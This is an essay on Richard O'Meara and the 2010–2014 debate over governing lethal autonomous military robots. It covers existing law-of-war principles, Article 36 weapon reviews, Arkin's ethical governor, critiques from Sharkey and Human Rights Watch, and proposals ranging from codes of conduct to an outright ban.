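# Richard O'Meara and the early debate on governing autonomous weapons, 2010–2014

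## O'Meara and the rules that already applied to military robots

Richard M. O'Meara is a retired US Army brigadier general, a lawyer and a teacher of global affairs who wrote between 2011 and 2014 on how states should govern military robots. He brought military and legal experience to the early debate on autonomous weapons, in which most authors were roboticists, philosophers or law professors. He argued that the law already governing armed force, such as the Geneva Conventions, should extend to robots. He treated that law as a starting point, to which states could add rules as the machines became more capable and more common.

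The debate took shape while people still controlled most armed robots. Pilots on the ground flew the drones that struck targets in Pakistan and Afghanistan. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, a 2011 paper by O'Meara and ten other researchers, including Marchant and Allenby, gave two reasons for expecting this to change. Radio links fail, and a robot that loses its link has to keep working without orders. People also make decisions more slowly than machines, so human control slows a fast weapon down. The US Congress had already asked in 2001 that a third of deep-strike aircraft operate without crews by 2010, and a third of ground vehicles by 2015. Yet no law or treaty dealt specifically with military robots, and O'Meara's work starts from the open question of how much existing law covered them anyway.

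### Three texts, one of them shared

The 2011 article appeared in the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*. Its authors belonged to the robotics group of CETMONS, the Consortium on Emerging Technologies, Military Operations, and National Security, which ethics centers at Arizona State University, Case Western Reserve University and the US Naval Academy had founded. O'Meara was a former fellow of the Naval Academy's center and an adjunct teacher at Rutgers University. Gary Marchant, the first author, was a law professor at Arizona State. The others included Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who wanted to build the legal limits into the weapon, and Jared Silberman, an arms-control lawyer for the US Navy. Four of the eleven held or had held posts with the Navy or its schools. These ties to the armed forces are relevant to the group's rather favorable description of American conduct in war.

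O'Meara wrote the other two texts alone. One is "Contemporary Governance Architecture Regarding Robotics Technologies: An Assessment", chapter 10 of the MIT Press collection *Robot Ethics*. In *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*, Patrick Lin (2011), one of the book's editors, explained that it moves from trying to program ethics into a robot to robots in war, and then to law because governance can also promote the ethical use of military robots. O'Meara's chapter opens the part on law. The reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describe it as an account of how to extend existing legal structures to robots, as a first step toward a framework that keeps up with their growing sophistication. They liked the individual chapters on law but thought the part as a whole covered too much ground for a substantive discussion.

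The other is a short book, *Governing Military Technologies in the 21st Century* (O'Meara, 2014), which discusses robots alongside nanotechnology, cyberwar, human enhancement and non-lethal weapons. O'Meara was worried about innovation more broadly, which he called "democratized" because almost anyone can now take part in it, under few constraints. He wrote that it flourishes where nobody regulates it. He compared new technology to a genie, since the general who orders it and the politician who pays for it do not understand how it works, and the experts who do are already working on the next one. He also drew on the historian Williamson Murray, who held that military research drove civilian technology from 1914 to 1989 and that the direction has since reversed. If Murray is right, rules addressed only to armies and arms makers will miss much of the research that leads to new weapons.

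The publisher's page for O'Meara's book carries endorsements from Arkin, Lin, Braden Allenby and George Lucas. All four were his co-authors on the 2011 article, so their praise is poor evidence of how others received the book. It did reach a military readership. Jose de Arimateia da Cruz (2015) published a two-page review of it in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College.

The arguments in the 2011 article are harder to attribute than this list suggests. O'Meara may well have drafted Part IV, which judges "contemporary governance architecture regarding the innovation and use of military robots". That phrase is nearly the title of his chapter, and chapter 5 of the 2014 book is called "Contemporary Governance and Architecture". But all eleven authors signed the article, and although a footnote credits Arkin's earlier book for the section on technology, none credits O'Meara for the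 section on law. Part IV's argument therefore has to count as the group's, and the evidence for O'Meara's own position is his chapter and the book.

### Where autonomy begins

Marchant and colleagues defined a lethal autonomous robot (LAR) as a robotic weapon that can use lethal force without human control or intervention, and they expected such weapons in the "not-too-distant" future. But Phalanx, one of their own examples, literally fit that definition decades before their article. This rapid-fire gun, which defends US warships against incoming missiles, can search for a target, track it, fire and check whether the target is destroyed, without anyone directing these steps. The group avoided classing it as a LAR by noting that a human remained in charge of such systems and responsible for them, though without supervising each shot. Elsewhere they described the lethal function more narrowly,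 as identifying and eliminating a human target, which would exclude a gun aimed at missiles.

The Aegis system, the computer that controls the weapons on many US Navy ships, shows the difficulty better, because its crew can choose among four settings:

- In "semiautomatic", people keep control of the decision to fire.
- In "automatic special", people set the priorities and Aegis works out how to carry them out.
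- In "automatic", people stay in the loop but the system works without their input.
- In "casualty", the system does whatever it calculates is necessary to save the ship.

The hardware is the same in all four, so autonomy here depends on how the crew uses the machine on a given day. A law that sorted weapons into autonomous and non-autonomous types would have to put the same ship in both.

Marchant and colleagues added further awkward cases. The same tracked robot may carry cargo in the morning and a machine gun in the afternoon. A land mine may lie inert until its sensors detect the right conditions. In a swarm of insect-sized machines, each one may be too simple to count as a robot while the swarm as a whole behaves intelligently. They concluded that intent matters more than hardware in deciding what a LAR is, and that rules written around a technology may not work as intended. Later in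 the article they warned that limits based on intended use are exceptionally difficult to verify without intrusive inspections. This warning is in tension with their emphasis on intent, and they did not reconcile the two. The difficulty of defining a LAR does lend some support to O'Meara's starting point, because the general rules of war cover every means of attack and so apply to Phalanx or an armed robot before anyone has agreed what to call it.

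### Five principles from the law of war

International humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, contains many treaties on particular weapons, among them poison gas, germ weapons, blinding lasers and land mines. None mentions robots, but some rules cover weapons that act after their users have left. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. Marchant and colleagues cited this rule while discussing unmanned undersea vehicles that lose their mother ship, and argued that somebody would probably remain legally responsible for a drifting vehicle, however autonomous it was.

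The group found five principles underlying the separate treaties that the United States, by their account, "acknowledges and generally honors", even though it has not joined every treaty. The first bans weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. This rule concerns a weapon's design, since the harm is foreseeable when the weapon leaves the laboratory, whoever ends up using it. It therefore does little to restrict autonomy. The TALON SWORDS, a small tracked robot that US forces took to Iraq, could carry an ordinary M240 machine gun, whose bullets cause the same wounds whether a soldier or a program fires them.

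The second principle, military necessity, permits force that the law does not otherwise forbid and that is indispensable for making the enemy submit quickly, with the least loss of life and resources. The reasoning is that a short war spares both sides. The group pointed out that applying the principle to a new technology requires first knowing what victory means in the conflict at hand and how to tell that the enemy has submitted. These are judgments about the purpose of a war, which cannot be made just by improving a robot's sensors.

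The third, proportionality, bans attacks whose expected harm to civilians and their property is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The law gives no formula for comparing the two. A commander deciding whether to destroy a bridge, for example, has to estimate both its military value at that moment in the campaign and the likely civilian deaths, then weigh one against the other. The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubted that machines would do this reliably in the foreseeable future. The group reported his doubt but did not endorse it.

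The fourth principle is distinction, which Marchant and colleagues called "discrimination" and placed at "the heart of moral judgment". It requires attackers to direct their attacks at military targets and never at civilians. A force violates it by attacking with no specific military objective, using a weapon that it cannot aim at one, or using a weapon whose effects it cannot contain. A robot's compliance therefore depends on both its ability to recognize a target and the orders its users give it. Arkin and his critics disagreed most sharply about whether any machine could meet the standard.

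The last rule is command responsibility, which makes superiors liable if they fail to act when they could foresee that their subordinates would break the law. It rests on an old bargain in which soldiers act and their superiors decide when and how, and a robot cannot be a party to that bargain. Sparrow had considered whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine could be blamed for a robot's war crime, and found serious difficulties with each. The group stayed neutral on his conclusion but followed one line of liability further than most writers of the time. If a civilian programmer writes no code for recognizing a white flag and the robot then shoots people trying to surrender, the law might "reach back" to the programmer. The group offered this as a possibility and cited no case in which a court had held a programmer liable this way.

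### A precise test that states refused

All five principles are broad, and an obvious remedy would be to put numbers on them. The International Committee of the Red Cross tried this with the first. At a meeting in Montreux in 1996 it set out the SIrUS criteria, named after "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". As Marchant and colleagues summarized them, a weapon would fail if its use resulted in any one of the following:

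- a specific disease, abnormal physiological state, permanent disability or disfigurement;
- deaths among more than 25% of the wounded in the field, or more than 5% of those who reach a hospital;
- wounds of the gravest class, grade 3, on the Red Cross's own scale;
- effects for which medicine has no well-recognized and proven treatment.

A surgeon with good records could apply most of this list. The United States rejected it, as did states generally, though they still supported the ban on inhumane weapons that the list was meant to make precise. Donna Verchio's 2001 reply in the *Air Force Law Review* was titled "Just Say No!" The group reported the objection that the test is purely medical. It measures injuries and leaves out military necessity, so a weapon could fail however much it did to shorten a war.

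One can imagine a similar threshold for robots, such as a maximum rate at which a machine may mistake civilians for fighters. It would be clear, and engineers could test against it. But armed forces would have to accept in advance that a weapon they find useful might fail the test, which they declined to do in the 1990s. They would not necessarily refuse again. A threshold for robots could, for instance, be based on how well human soldiers perform, which would meet part of the objection.

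### Article 36 and the review of new weapons

States did accept a procedure for reviewing new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review. Its lawyers check whether any treaty or customary rule prohibits the specific weapon, and whether the weapon complies with general rules, including those that protect civilians from indiscriminate effects and combatants from unnecessary suffering. They need the weapon's technical description and information about its actual performance and its effects on health and the environment, so the review also requires engineers and doctors.

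Marchant and colleagues made two errors in describing this duty. They dated the protocol to 1997, although their own footnote gives the correct date, 8 June 1977, and they called the United States a non-signatory, when it had signed the protocol but not ratified it. Their conclusion still holds, because Article 36 binds only states that have become parties. They thought the article could still set the standard by which others judge any country that fields a new weapon. They also expected pressure from national courts. Belgium, Germany and Spain had considered prosecutions under universal jurisdiction, which lets a state try certain grave crimes wherever they occurred, and the group saw no reason why such cases could not one day extend to people who develop or field unlawful weapons.

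The weak point of the review, when applied to a robot, is the word "performance". The group noted elsewhere in the article that teams write programs of millions of lines which no single member knows in full, and that parts of such programs may interact in ways nobody has tested. In 2007 a semi-autonomous anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers by accident. Machines that learn add to the difficulty, because if designers could predict what a robot would do in every situation, they would program it to do that and it would not need to learn. A review before deployment can establish how such a machine behaved in its trials, but it provides much less evidence of how the machine will behave a year later in a city where nobody tested it. The group did not connect its remarks on unpredictability with Article 36, but the connection matters because the review is the one existing rule that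 obliges a state to examine a new robot before using it.

### Four marks of good governance

To judge the whole collection of rules, Marchant and colleagues set out four features of governance that people actually obey. First, it has clear aims and identifies the exact problem to solve or change to make. Second, its norms are realistic, describing what people can achieve under present political, cultural and legal constraints rather than ideals. Third, everyone with a stake in the outcome takes part in making the rules. Fourth, its results can be assessed, so that lawmakers can measure whether a rule works and amend it if it does not. The group added that governance should not lay "too heavy of a legislative hand" on the competition that produces new technology.

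They judged current arrangements "wholly inadequate" by these standards, and their evidence went beyond the principles of war. Professional codes for engineers, doctors and psychologists dealt mostly with duties to clients and competitors, and often included no concrete duty concerning an invention's wider effects. South Korea had proposed a code of ethics for robots, but had yet to work out its terms and seemed mainly concerned with social problems such as addiction to robots. They also saw no urgency in Washington about coordinating policy on new technologies, and quoted as an example a presidential advisory council that in 2008 had found no need for new ethical principles for nanotechnology.

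They thought states could use the existing codes, treaties, military doctrines and watchdog groups as a framework for clearer goals and prohibitions, instead of starting again. The reviewers of *Robot Ethics* found a similar position in O'Meara's own chapter, which is the best reason to think that he and the group agreed on this.

The four marks are sensible, but the group did not apply them to each rule, and doing so shows how hard they are to satisfy together. The SIrUS criteria had a clear aim and measurable results, but failed because states would not accept them. Proportionality is widely accepted, partly because it leaves so much to the commander's judgment, but this also makes compliance hard to measure. Article 36 comes closer than either because it sets a definite task that states have agreed to perform, but it leaves the assessment to the government that wants the weapon. Marchant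 and colleagues attributed the weakness of the principles to their "ambiguous meaning and uncertain legal binding status". They thought such principles were unlikely to restrain lethal robots on their own, so states might need further oversight through treaties or soft law, which consists of norms that nobody can enforce in court.

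## Whether a machine can obey the law of war: Arkin's ethical governor and Sharkey's objection

Engineers might restrain a robot with the law more directly by writing the law into its software. Ronald Arkin, one of O'Meara's co-authors on the 2011 article, tried to do this at the Georgia Institute of Technology with US Army funding. His laboratory designed an "ethical governor", a software component that blocks a robot's lethal action unless encoded legal rules allow it. Arkin explained the design and the reasons for it in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He argued more broadly that robots might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do.

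### Turning laws into conditions a program can check

Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits. In his design, one program controls the robot's ordinary behavior, and the governor sits between that program and the weapon. When the program proposes an attack, the governor either allows or cancels it. If it cancels the attack, it reports the reason and the robot continues its mission. *Ronald C. Arkin*, Just Security's synopsis of the book, lists the governor as one of four design options. Another, "ethical behavioral control", would act earlier, so that the robot could select only lawful actions.

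The governor works from a database of rules, each with a plain-language description for people and a logical formula for the machine. For example, the rule protecting cultural property forbids the robot to fire if it has identified a target and that target is close to a cultural landmark. Prohibitions like this one come from international humanitarian law and stay in the database from one mission to the next. The rules of engagement, which are the orders that set when and where a force may fight, change with each mission. They add prohibitions, as well as obligations such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged".

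Arkin included obligations because he did not think legal permission was a good enough reason to kill. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argued that a robot should use lethal force only when its orders require it. A robot that comes across a lawful target outside its orders therefore leaves it alone. Once people have authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for the mission, four things must hold before the robot fires:

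1. The robot's certainty that it has identified the target, λ, reaches a threshold, τ, set before the mission.
2. No active prohibition applies.
3. At least one active obligation applies.
4. The robot can find a way to attack whose expected collateral damage is acceptable for that target.

The fourth condition is Arkin's version of proportionality. Each target has a "military necessity" rating from 1 to 5, and a table gives the collateral damage that each rating permits: none at level 1, low at 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5. The program picks the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards the points where firing would break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected harm to people and buildings. If that harm exceeds the limit in the table, the program tries a less effective weapon. If it runs out of weapons,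 the robot does not fire.

### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

Arkin's laboratory tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The scenario re-creates a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The program counts a cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack at the second condition.

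Another scenario tests the whole procedure. The simulated drone, carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs, finds a small enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The researchers set the drone's control program to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor can stop it. The drone has identified the convoy with enough certainty, and the convoy is inside the area where the mission allows attacks. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, but the obligation to engage enemy convoys does, so the governor moves on to proportionality.

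The laboratory's figures gave a Hellfire a 20% chance of destroying such a convoy and a GBU-12 a 90% chance, so the program chose the bomb. It rejected release points from which the blast would damage the hospital, because the law protects hospitals. It also rejected points that would damage the apartment building, because the convoy's military necessity was rated only 2 and the table allowed little collateral damage. It eventually found a point that would spare both buildings and approved the attack from there, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

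The program did what its designers wanted, but they had supplied in advance everything that is hard to determine in practice. They acknowledged that they had invented the weapon figures and the limits in the table. They also assumed that a robot could tell fighters from civilians in the confusion of battle and calculate how certain each identification was, which they called a major assumption of the research. In the case of the taxi, a military lawyer would ask whether destroying a low-priority convoy was worth those lives. The researchers had already answered that question by rating the convoy 2 and deciding what level 2 permits.

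### Making someone accept responsibility

Arkin's design also included a "responsibility adviser", his answer to Sparrow's worry that nobody could fairly be blamed for a robot's war crime. The operator logs in with a military ID and the date of their last training, and the software checks both. The operator then chooses from missions that a commander has approved, and accepts each obligation one at a time after reading a plain explanation and related cases from the news. The software then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

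Arkin and colleagues had built only part of this by 2009. In their feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user, and the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The test did not show whether a real operator would think about them or just click through, and the group planned to study that next.

They also considered letting people overrule the governor. Two authorized people would have to agree before a robot could fire against its rules, and the software would immediately notify military lawyers and international authorities. A single operator could stop an attack. The group thought it might be wiser not to let people override a prohibition at all, so that the system could err only by holding fire.

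They kept opaque machine learning out of the governor itself so that operators could inspect every rule they accepted responsibility for. This partly answers the concern in the 2011 article that nobody can predict what a learning robot will do. But the governor depends on λ, which comes from a separate recognition system. If that system misidentifies a civilian as a fighter with high confidence, the governor will apply the rules for attacking fighters to that civilian.

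### The comparison with soldiers

Arkin wanted to build such a machine because he thought robots might come to violate the law of war less often than soldiers do. Robots lack some of the motives that lead soldiers to violate it. One of his main critics was Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield and a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC).

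Arkin's premise about soldiers in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) relied heavily on a US Surgeon General's survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Some 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Asked whether they would turn in a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not say yes.

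Sharkey accepted that some soldiers behave unethically but did not think this meant robots would do better. He wanted the money spent on ethical training and closer monitoring of troops. The survey Arkin used as evidence also covered troops fighting insurgents who lived among civilians, whereas by 2013 he was proposing robots mainly for wars between states, in narrow situations where fewer moral questions arise. Soldiers may well behave better in those situations too, so the survey probably overstates how much a robot could improve on them.

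The later essay *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* describes parts of Arkin's architecture as dated but defends his standard that a robot need only perform better than the average soldier. This standard is reasonable if someone can measure how both perform. Arkin had survey answers for the soldiers and a simulation for the robot, which are not comparable.

The premise about motives is more convincing. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. It also will not seek revenge for a dead friend. Arkin added that robots could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. He cited the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The point about self-protection does not depend on better artificial intelligence,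 but it applies equally to a remotely controlled robot, which leaves the decision to fire with a person. Arkin answered that abuses also occur with remotely controlled drones, so having a human operator does not guarantee that they will be prevented.

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) objected to the language of this argument. He quoted the 2011 article that O'Meara co-signed, which lists among the advantages of robots that "they can be designed without emotions that cloud their judgment". This wording wrongly suggests that robots would have emotions unless they were designed not to. Almost the same words appear in Arkin's 2010 article, so they are poor evidence of what O'Meara thought about robots.

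Sharkey gave the example of Arkin's proposed "guilt" function, a single number that rises with each violation. Once it passes a maximum, the robot can no longer fire. Sharkey compared the function to a thermostat and suggested "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name. He worried that politicians and generals would believe such machines had a conscience. His complaint about the name is fair, but a device that disables a weapon after repeated errors could still be useful.

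### Civilians and the two proportionality problems

In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (Sharkey, 2009), Sharkey raised two technical objections to the idea that robots could obey the law of war. They could not tell combatants from noncombatants, and they could not ensure a proportionate response. In 2012 he gave three reasons why telling combatants from noncombatants was difficult. Robots' sensors could detect that something was a human but not much more. The law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer can turn into code, since Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. And robots lacked the common sense that people use to interpret what they see. His example was the Israeli Harpy, a weapon that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. The Harpy can check whether a radar signal is friendly, but it cannot tell whether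 the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school.

Sharkey's remarks about sensors describe the machines of 2012, and machine vision has improved greatly since then. Better vision may not make up for the missing definition, however, because in a war against insurgents, whether someone is a lawful target often depends on what they are doing and why. Sharkey expected limited discrimination in narrow conditions within fifty years. He suspected that matching human judgment might be computationally intractable, though as a scientist he would not rule out a surprise.

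Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aim point that cause the least collateral damage, and the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". In his example, such software might reduce the number of children killed near a school from 200 to 50. The hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all, given what the attack would achieve. He thought accountable commanders had to make this decision.

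The convoy scenario supports Sharkey, because Arkin's program solved the easy problem by searching for a release point but took the answer to the hard one from a table. The table arguably lets commanders make that judgment in advance, but they would be making it before they knew about the taxi, and the value of a target can change during a battle.

Sharkey also pointed out that the governor had no sensors of its own and relied entirely on systems that others had yet to develop. Arkin agreed that the work was unfinished, and in his 2010 article he listed "daunting problems", including how to recognize combatants better and translate treaties into a form that machines can use. The two men largely agreed on what robots could do at the time, but Arkin saw no fundamental scientific barrier to better ones, while Sharkey thought it reckless to rely on advances that might never come.

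In an interview for Dabringer's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Sharkey nonetheless said that work like Arkin's would be needed if autonomous armed robots were inevitable. He expected the governor to raise more problems than it solved, and called that "the only way to make progress". But he feared that the promise of a technical fix would quiet political opposition before the fix existed.

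### Human Rights Watch's criticism and Arkin's reply

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) brought the governor to a wider audience. The report discusses "fully autonomous weapons", which select and attack targets without meaningful human involvement, and calls Arkin's design the "most comprehensive architecture" for making them obey the law. Human Rights Watch concludes that these weapons would appear unable to comply even with such a mechanism. On proportionality, it cites the Red Cross's commentary, which treats the test as a matter of common sense and good faith, and the "reasonable military commander" standard that international courts use. It argues that an algorithm that compares quantities could not reproduce that judgment.

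On distinction, Human Rights Watch argued that soldiers recognize people's intentions partly by sharing their emotions. It imagined a frightened mother running toward her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier would understand her fear, but a robot in his place might detect two armed people and a third running at it. Arkin's robot would hold fire when uncertain, so the remaining danger is that it would misidentify the family with high confidence. The example does not show that emotions are necessary, because a machine might learn to infer intentions from behavior alone, though nobody had demonstrated this in battle.

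Human Rights Watch also valued emotion as a restraint on killing. A soldier might spare a child who points a gun, even where the law would permit shooting. This example applies poorly to Arkin's governor, because his robot had no right of self-defense and could fire only under an explicit obligation. The general point is stronger, because Arkin himself cited a Second World War study, since disputed by historians, in which only 15% of the soldiers interviewed had fired at the enemy. If many people are so reluctant to kill, an army that replaces them with robots loses that reluctance as well as their rage and fear.

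In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin replied that a ban was premature. He accused Human Rights Watch of contradicting itself. It had once argued that armies fighting in cities had a moral duty to use precision-guided weapons, yet it now wanted to prohibit robots before research could show whether they too would save civilians. The parallel is imperfect, because a person chooses the target of a guided bomb. Arkin also objected that states could not enforce a ban in practice, citing a pope's ban on the crossbow in 1139.

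Arkin supported a moratorium to ensure that the technology met international standards before any state considered deploying it. He also wrote that he was not averse to a ban if international society wanted one. He and his critics therefore disagreed less than their language suggests. Both sides wanted states to hold back robots that could not comply with the law of war, but Arkin wanted the pause to end if research succeeded, while Sharkey wanted the prohibition to cover development as well.

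### Why governance did not have to wait for the answer

The 2011 article presents both sides of this dispute. Its technical section repeats Arkin's six reasons why robots might outperform soldiers, and its ethics section reports Sharkey's view that no computer can separate "combatants and innocents in a close-contact encounter". Marchant and colleagues left the dispute unresolved, calling it an "open question" whether lethal autonomous robots differed enough from existing weapons to justify barring their use. O'Meara's co-authorship of the article and Arkin's endorsement of O'Meara's 2014 book are therefore not evidence that O'Meara expected the governor to work.

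O'Meara's case for governance did not depend on whether the governor would work. If it fails, states need rules that keep unreliable robots off the battlefield. If it works, someone still has to decide how certain a robot must be before it fires and how many civilian deaths each kind of target can justify. Two countries could install the same software with different values for τ, and both could claim their robots obeyed the law. If it works only at sea or in open desert, states need rules that confine it to those places.

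But the content of those rules does depend on the technical answer. If Sharkey was right that machines may never be able to judge who is a civilian, there is little reason to let states develop the weapons while lawyers refine the rules. Human Rights Watch warned that governments become reluctant to give up a weapon once they have invested in it. Building up rules in steps therefore risks letting states acquire the weapons before the rules that would have stopped them are in place.

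## A ban now or rules built up in steps: O'Meara, ICRAC and Human Rights Watch

How serious that risk is depends on what the steps are and how fast states take them. The fullest list is in the 2011 article by Marchant, O'Meara and colleagues. They wanted coordinated international oversight of lethal robots but doubted that a formal treaty was practicable in the short term. They described four softer measures, ending with a framework convention, a treaty that starts with a process and few duties and gains binding protocols later. They thought such a convention would let states accept firmer commitments "on an incremental basis", so "incremental governance" is a fair name for the whole approach.

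### From codes of conduct to a framework convention

A code of conduct describes responsible behavior without making it a legal duty. The group's best example came from genetic engineering, where scientists worried about some early experiments met in 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California and worked out safety guidelines. A year later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into rules for the researchers it funded, and scientists around the world largely followed them. The group hoped that a code for military robots could play a similar role until states negotiated firmer rules. But the NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke its rules, whereas the main funders of military robots are the armed forces that want to use them.

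Another problem is that anyone can write a code. In synthetic biology, the US government and two associations had proposed competing codes, and nothing established which took precedence. The group suspected that the main benefit of a code might be the discussion needed to write it.

The next step was regular talks between officials of different countries. In the Australia Group, officials from 41 nations meet every year to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The group grew out of the use of such weapons in the Iran–Iraq war. Members keep a common list of materials with both civilian and military uses, and each controls their export under its own laws. Members are not legally obliged to do this, so the system relies on good faith. The system would also be hard to copy for robots, because they use cameras, processors and software that civilian firms sell widely. Marchant and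 colleagues expected these technologies to keep advancing regardless of the controls states placed on lethal robots.

Information sharing and other confidence-building measures are meant to reduce mistrust between rivals. The group's model was the Biosafety Clearing-House, a website where governments share their risk assessments and decisions on biotechnology products. For robots, it suggested that states exchange technical information on how to verify a future agreement, hold a conference, or commit to "a limited moratorium on the deployment of such systems". Only the moratorium would keep the weapons off the battlefield while states talked, though a state could abandon a voluntary pause whenever it liked. The group gave the moratorium one sentence and did not say how long it should last or what would end it.

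States that join a framework convention agree to meet regularly and negotiate protocols, which each can then ratify or decline. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer began as a weak agreement of this kind. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later with limits on the chemicals responsible, and amendments later tightened those limits. Because a framework convention imposes so few obligations at first, states that distrust each other or are unsure of the science can join without much risk. They can also attend meetings for years and never accept a protocol. The ozone case was relatively easy because industry found substitutes for most of the chemicals. The UN climate convention, another of the group's examples, has a much less encouraging record.

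### Doubts about an early treaty

Marchant and colleagues thought treaties took too much time and money to negotiate, were hard to enforce, and adapted poorly to changing technology. A state can refuse to ratify a treaty or withdraw from it. Treaties also bind only states, so they affect terrorist groups only indirectly, by obliging governments to police their own territory. Most of these weaknesses apply at least as strongly to soft law. A state willing to leave a treaty can ignore a code of conduct even more easily, and a terrorist group has no reason to follow either. The better arguments for starting with soft law are that it is quicker to agree on and easier to change.

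However, the group also drew on existing arms control agreements to list six things that a treaty on lethal robots could restrict.

| What a treaty can restrict | An existing example |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to acquire or keep germ weapons. |
| Research and development | The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to develop chemical weapons. |
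| Testing | The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. |
| Deployment | A 2002 treaty required the United States and Russia to cut deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. |
| Transfer | The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed members to pass nuclear weapons to anyone. |
| Use | A 1995 protocol bans the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently. |

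States have many choices between a total ban and no treaty at all. They could, for instance, permit research on autonomous weapons but forbid their export, or limit how many each country deploys.

The group also thought such rules could be added to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The group thought the most effective argument for covering robots would be that they cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. This was a poor choice, because the rule against such harm does little to restrict autonomy. The convention's full title also refers to weapons with "indiscriminate effects", which is much closer to what critics feared from robots.

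Marchant and colleagues did not recommend any single measure and thought states might combine several. When their article appeared, ASU News' *Article by law professor looks at implications of lethal autonomous military robots* quoted Marchant as saying, "We're not saying that military robots should be banned". E-International Relations' *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots* later cited the group among those who consider a ban "unrealistic, ineffective, or dangerous". That overstates the group's position, because they wrote that the wisdom of a ban was "far from clear" and pointed out that a campaign by non-governmental organizations had already led states to ban landmines.

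### ICRAC and the Berlin statement

ICRAC wanted states to discuss binding limits from the start. Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded it in Sheffield in September 2009. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for urgent international discussion of an arms control regime and proposed that states consider prohibiting armed autonomous systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". It also proposed banning robot space weapons and nuclear-armed robots, and limiting the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems.

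A year later, ICRAC organized an expert workshop in Berlin. Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung's *Arms Control for Robots* (2010), a page from a German peace research foundation, dates it to 20–22 September. Most participants voted for a statement calling for a ban on the further development, acquisition, deployment and use of autonomous robot weapons. Others disagreed with its wording or its politics, and some could not vote because of the institutions they worked for. Twenty-one people signed it individually.

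In the terms of the 2011 menu, ICRAC's Berlin statement called for a ban on one class of weapon and numerical limits on another. The limits were for remotely controlled armed robots and covered range, payload, endurance and numbers, with restrictions on very small models. The statement allowed exceptions where automation had long been customary or where people needed protection from immediate threats, which would probably cover a ship's defensive gun such as Phalanx. It left exact definitions to later negotiations on a global convention.

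Its reasons also went beyond the law of war. The signatories feared that robots would speed up warfare, destabilize relations between states and make it easier to start wars. A robot that never hit a civilian could still have these effects. The signatories accepted that their principle might make armed robots less effective in combat, and welcomed this as a form of arms control.

### The case in *Losing Humanity*

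Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012 with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. *Losing Humanity* defines fully autonomous weapons as those that attack without any human input or with too little human supervision to matter. For example, one operator watching dozens of aircraft in a swarm could not effectively control them. The organization admitted that drawing the line would require further study.

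Human Rights Watch classed the C-RAM, a land-based version of Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, as merely "automatic". Yet it also quoted the military analyst Peter Singer's observation that C-RAM operators have half a second to override the machine, which is very little supervision by the report's own test. Human Rights Watch was less worried about such weapons because they stay in one place and fire at munitions. These are sensible reasons, but they have nothing to do with how autonomous the weapon is. A workable ban would therefore have to specify what a machine may attack and where, as a regulation would.

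The legal argument begins with distinction. An insurgent without a uniform becomes a lawful target by taking a direct part in the fighting, but lawyers don't agree on what that means, and insurgents could also fool a robot by hiding their weapons. On proportionality, Human Rights Watch imagined an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. Cars are moving around the target, a school bus may arrive, and the military value of killing the leader depends on the state of the war. The aircraft would have to keep reassessing both the expected harm to civilians and the military value of the strike. This is a serious difficulty for a machine that works alone, but much less so for one that attacks only warships far out at sea.

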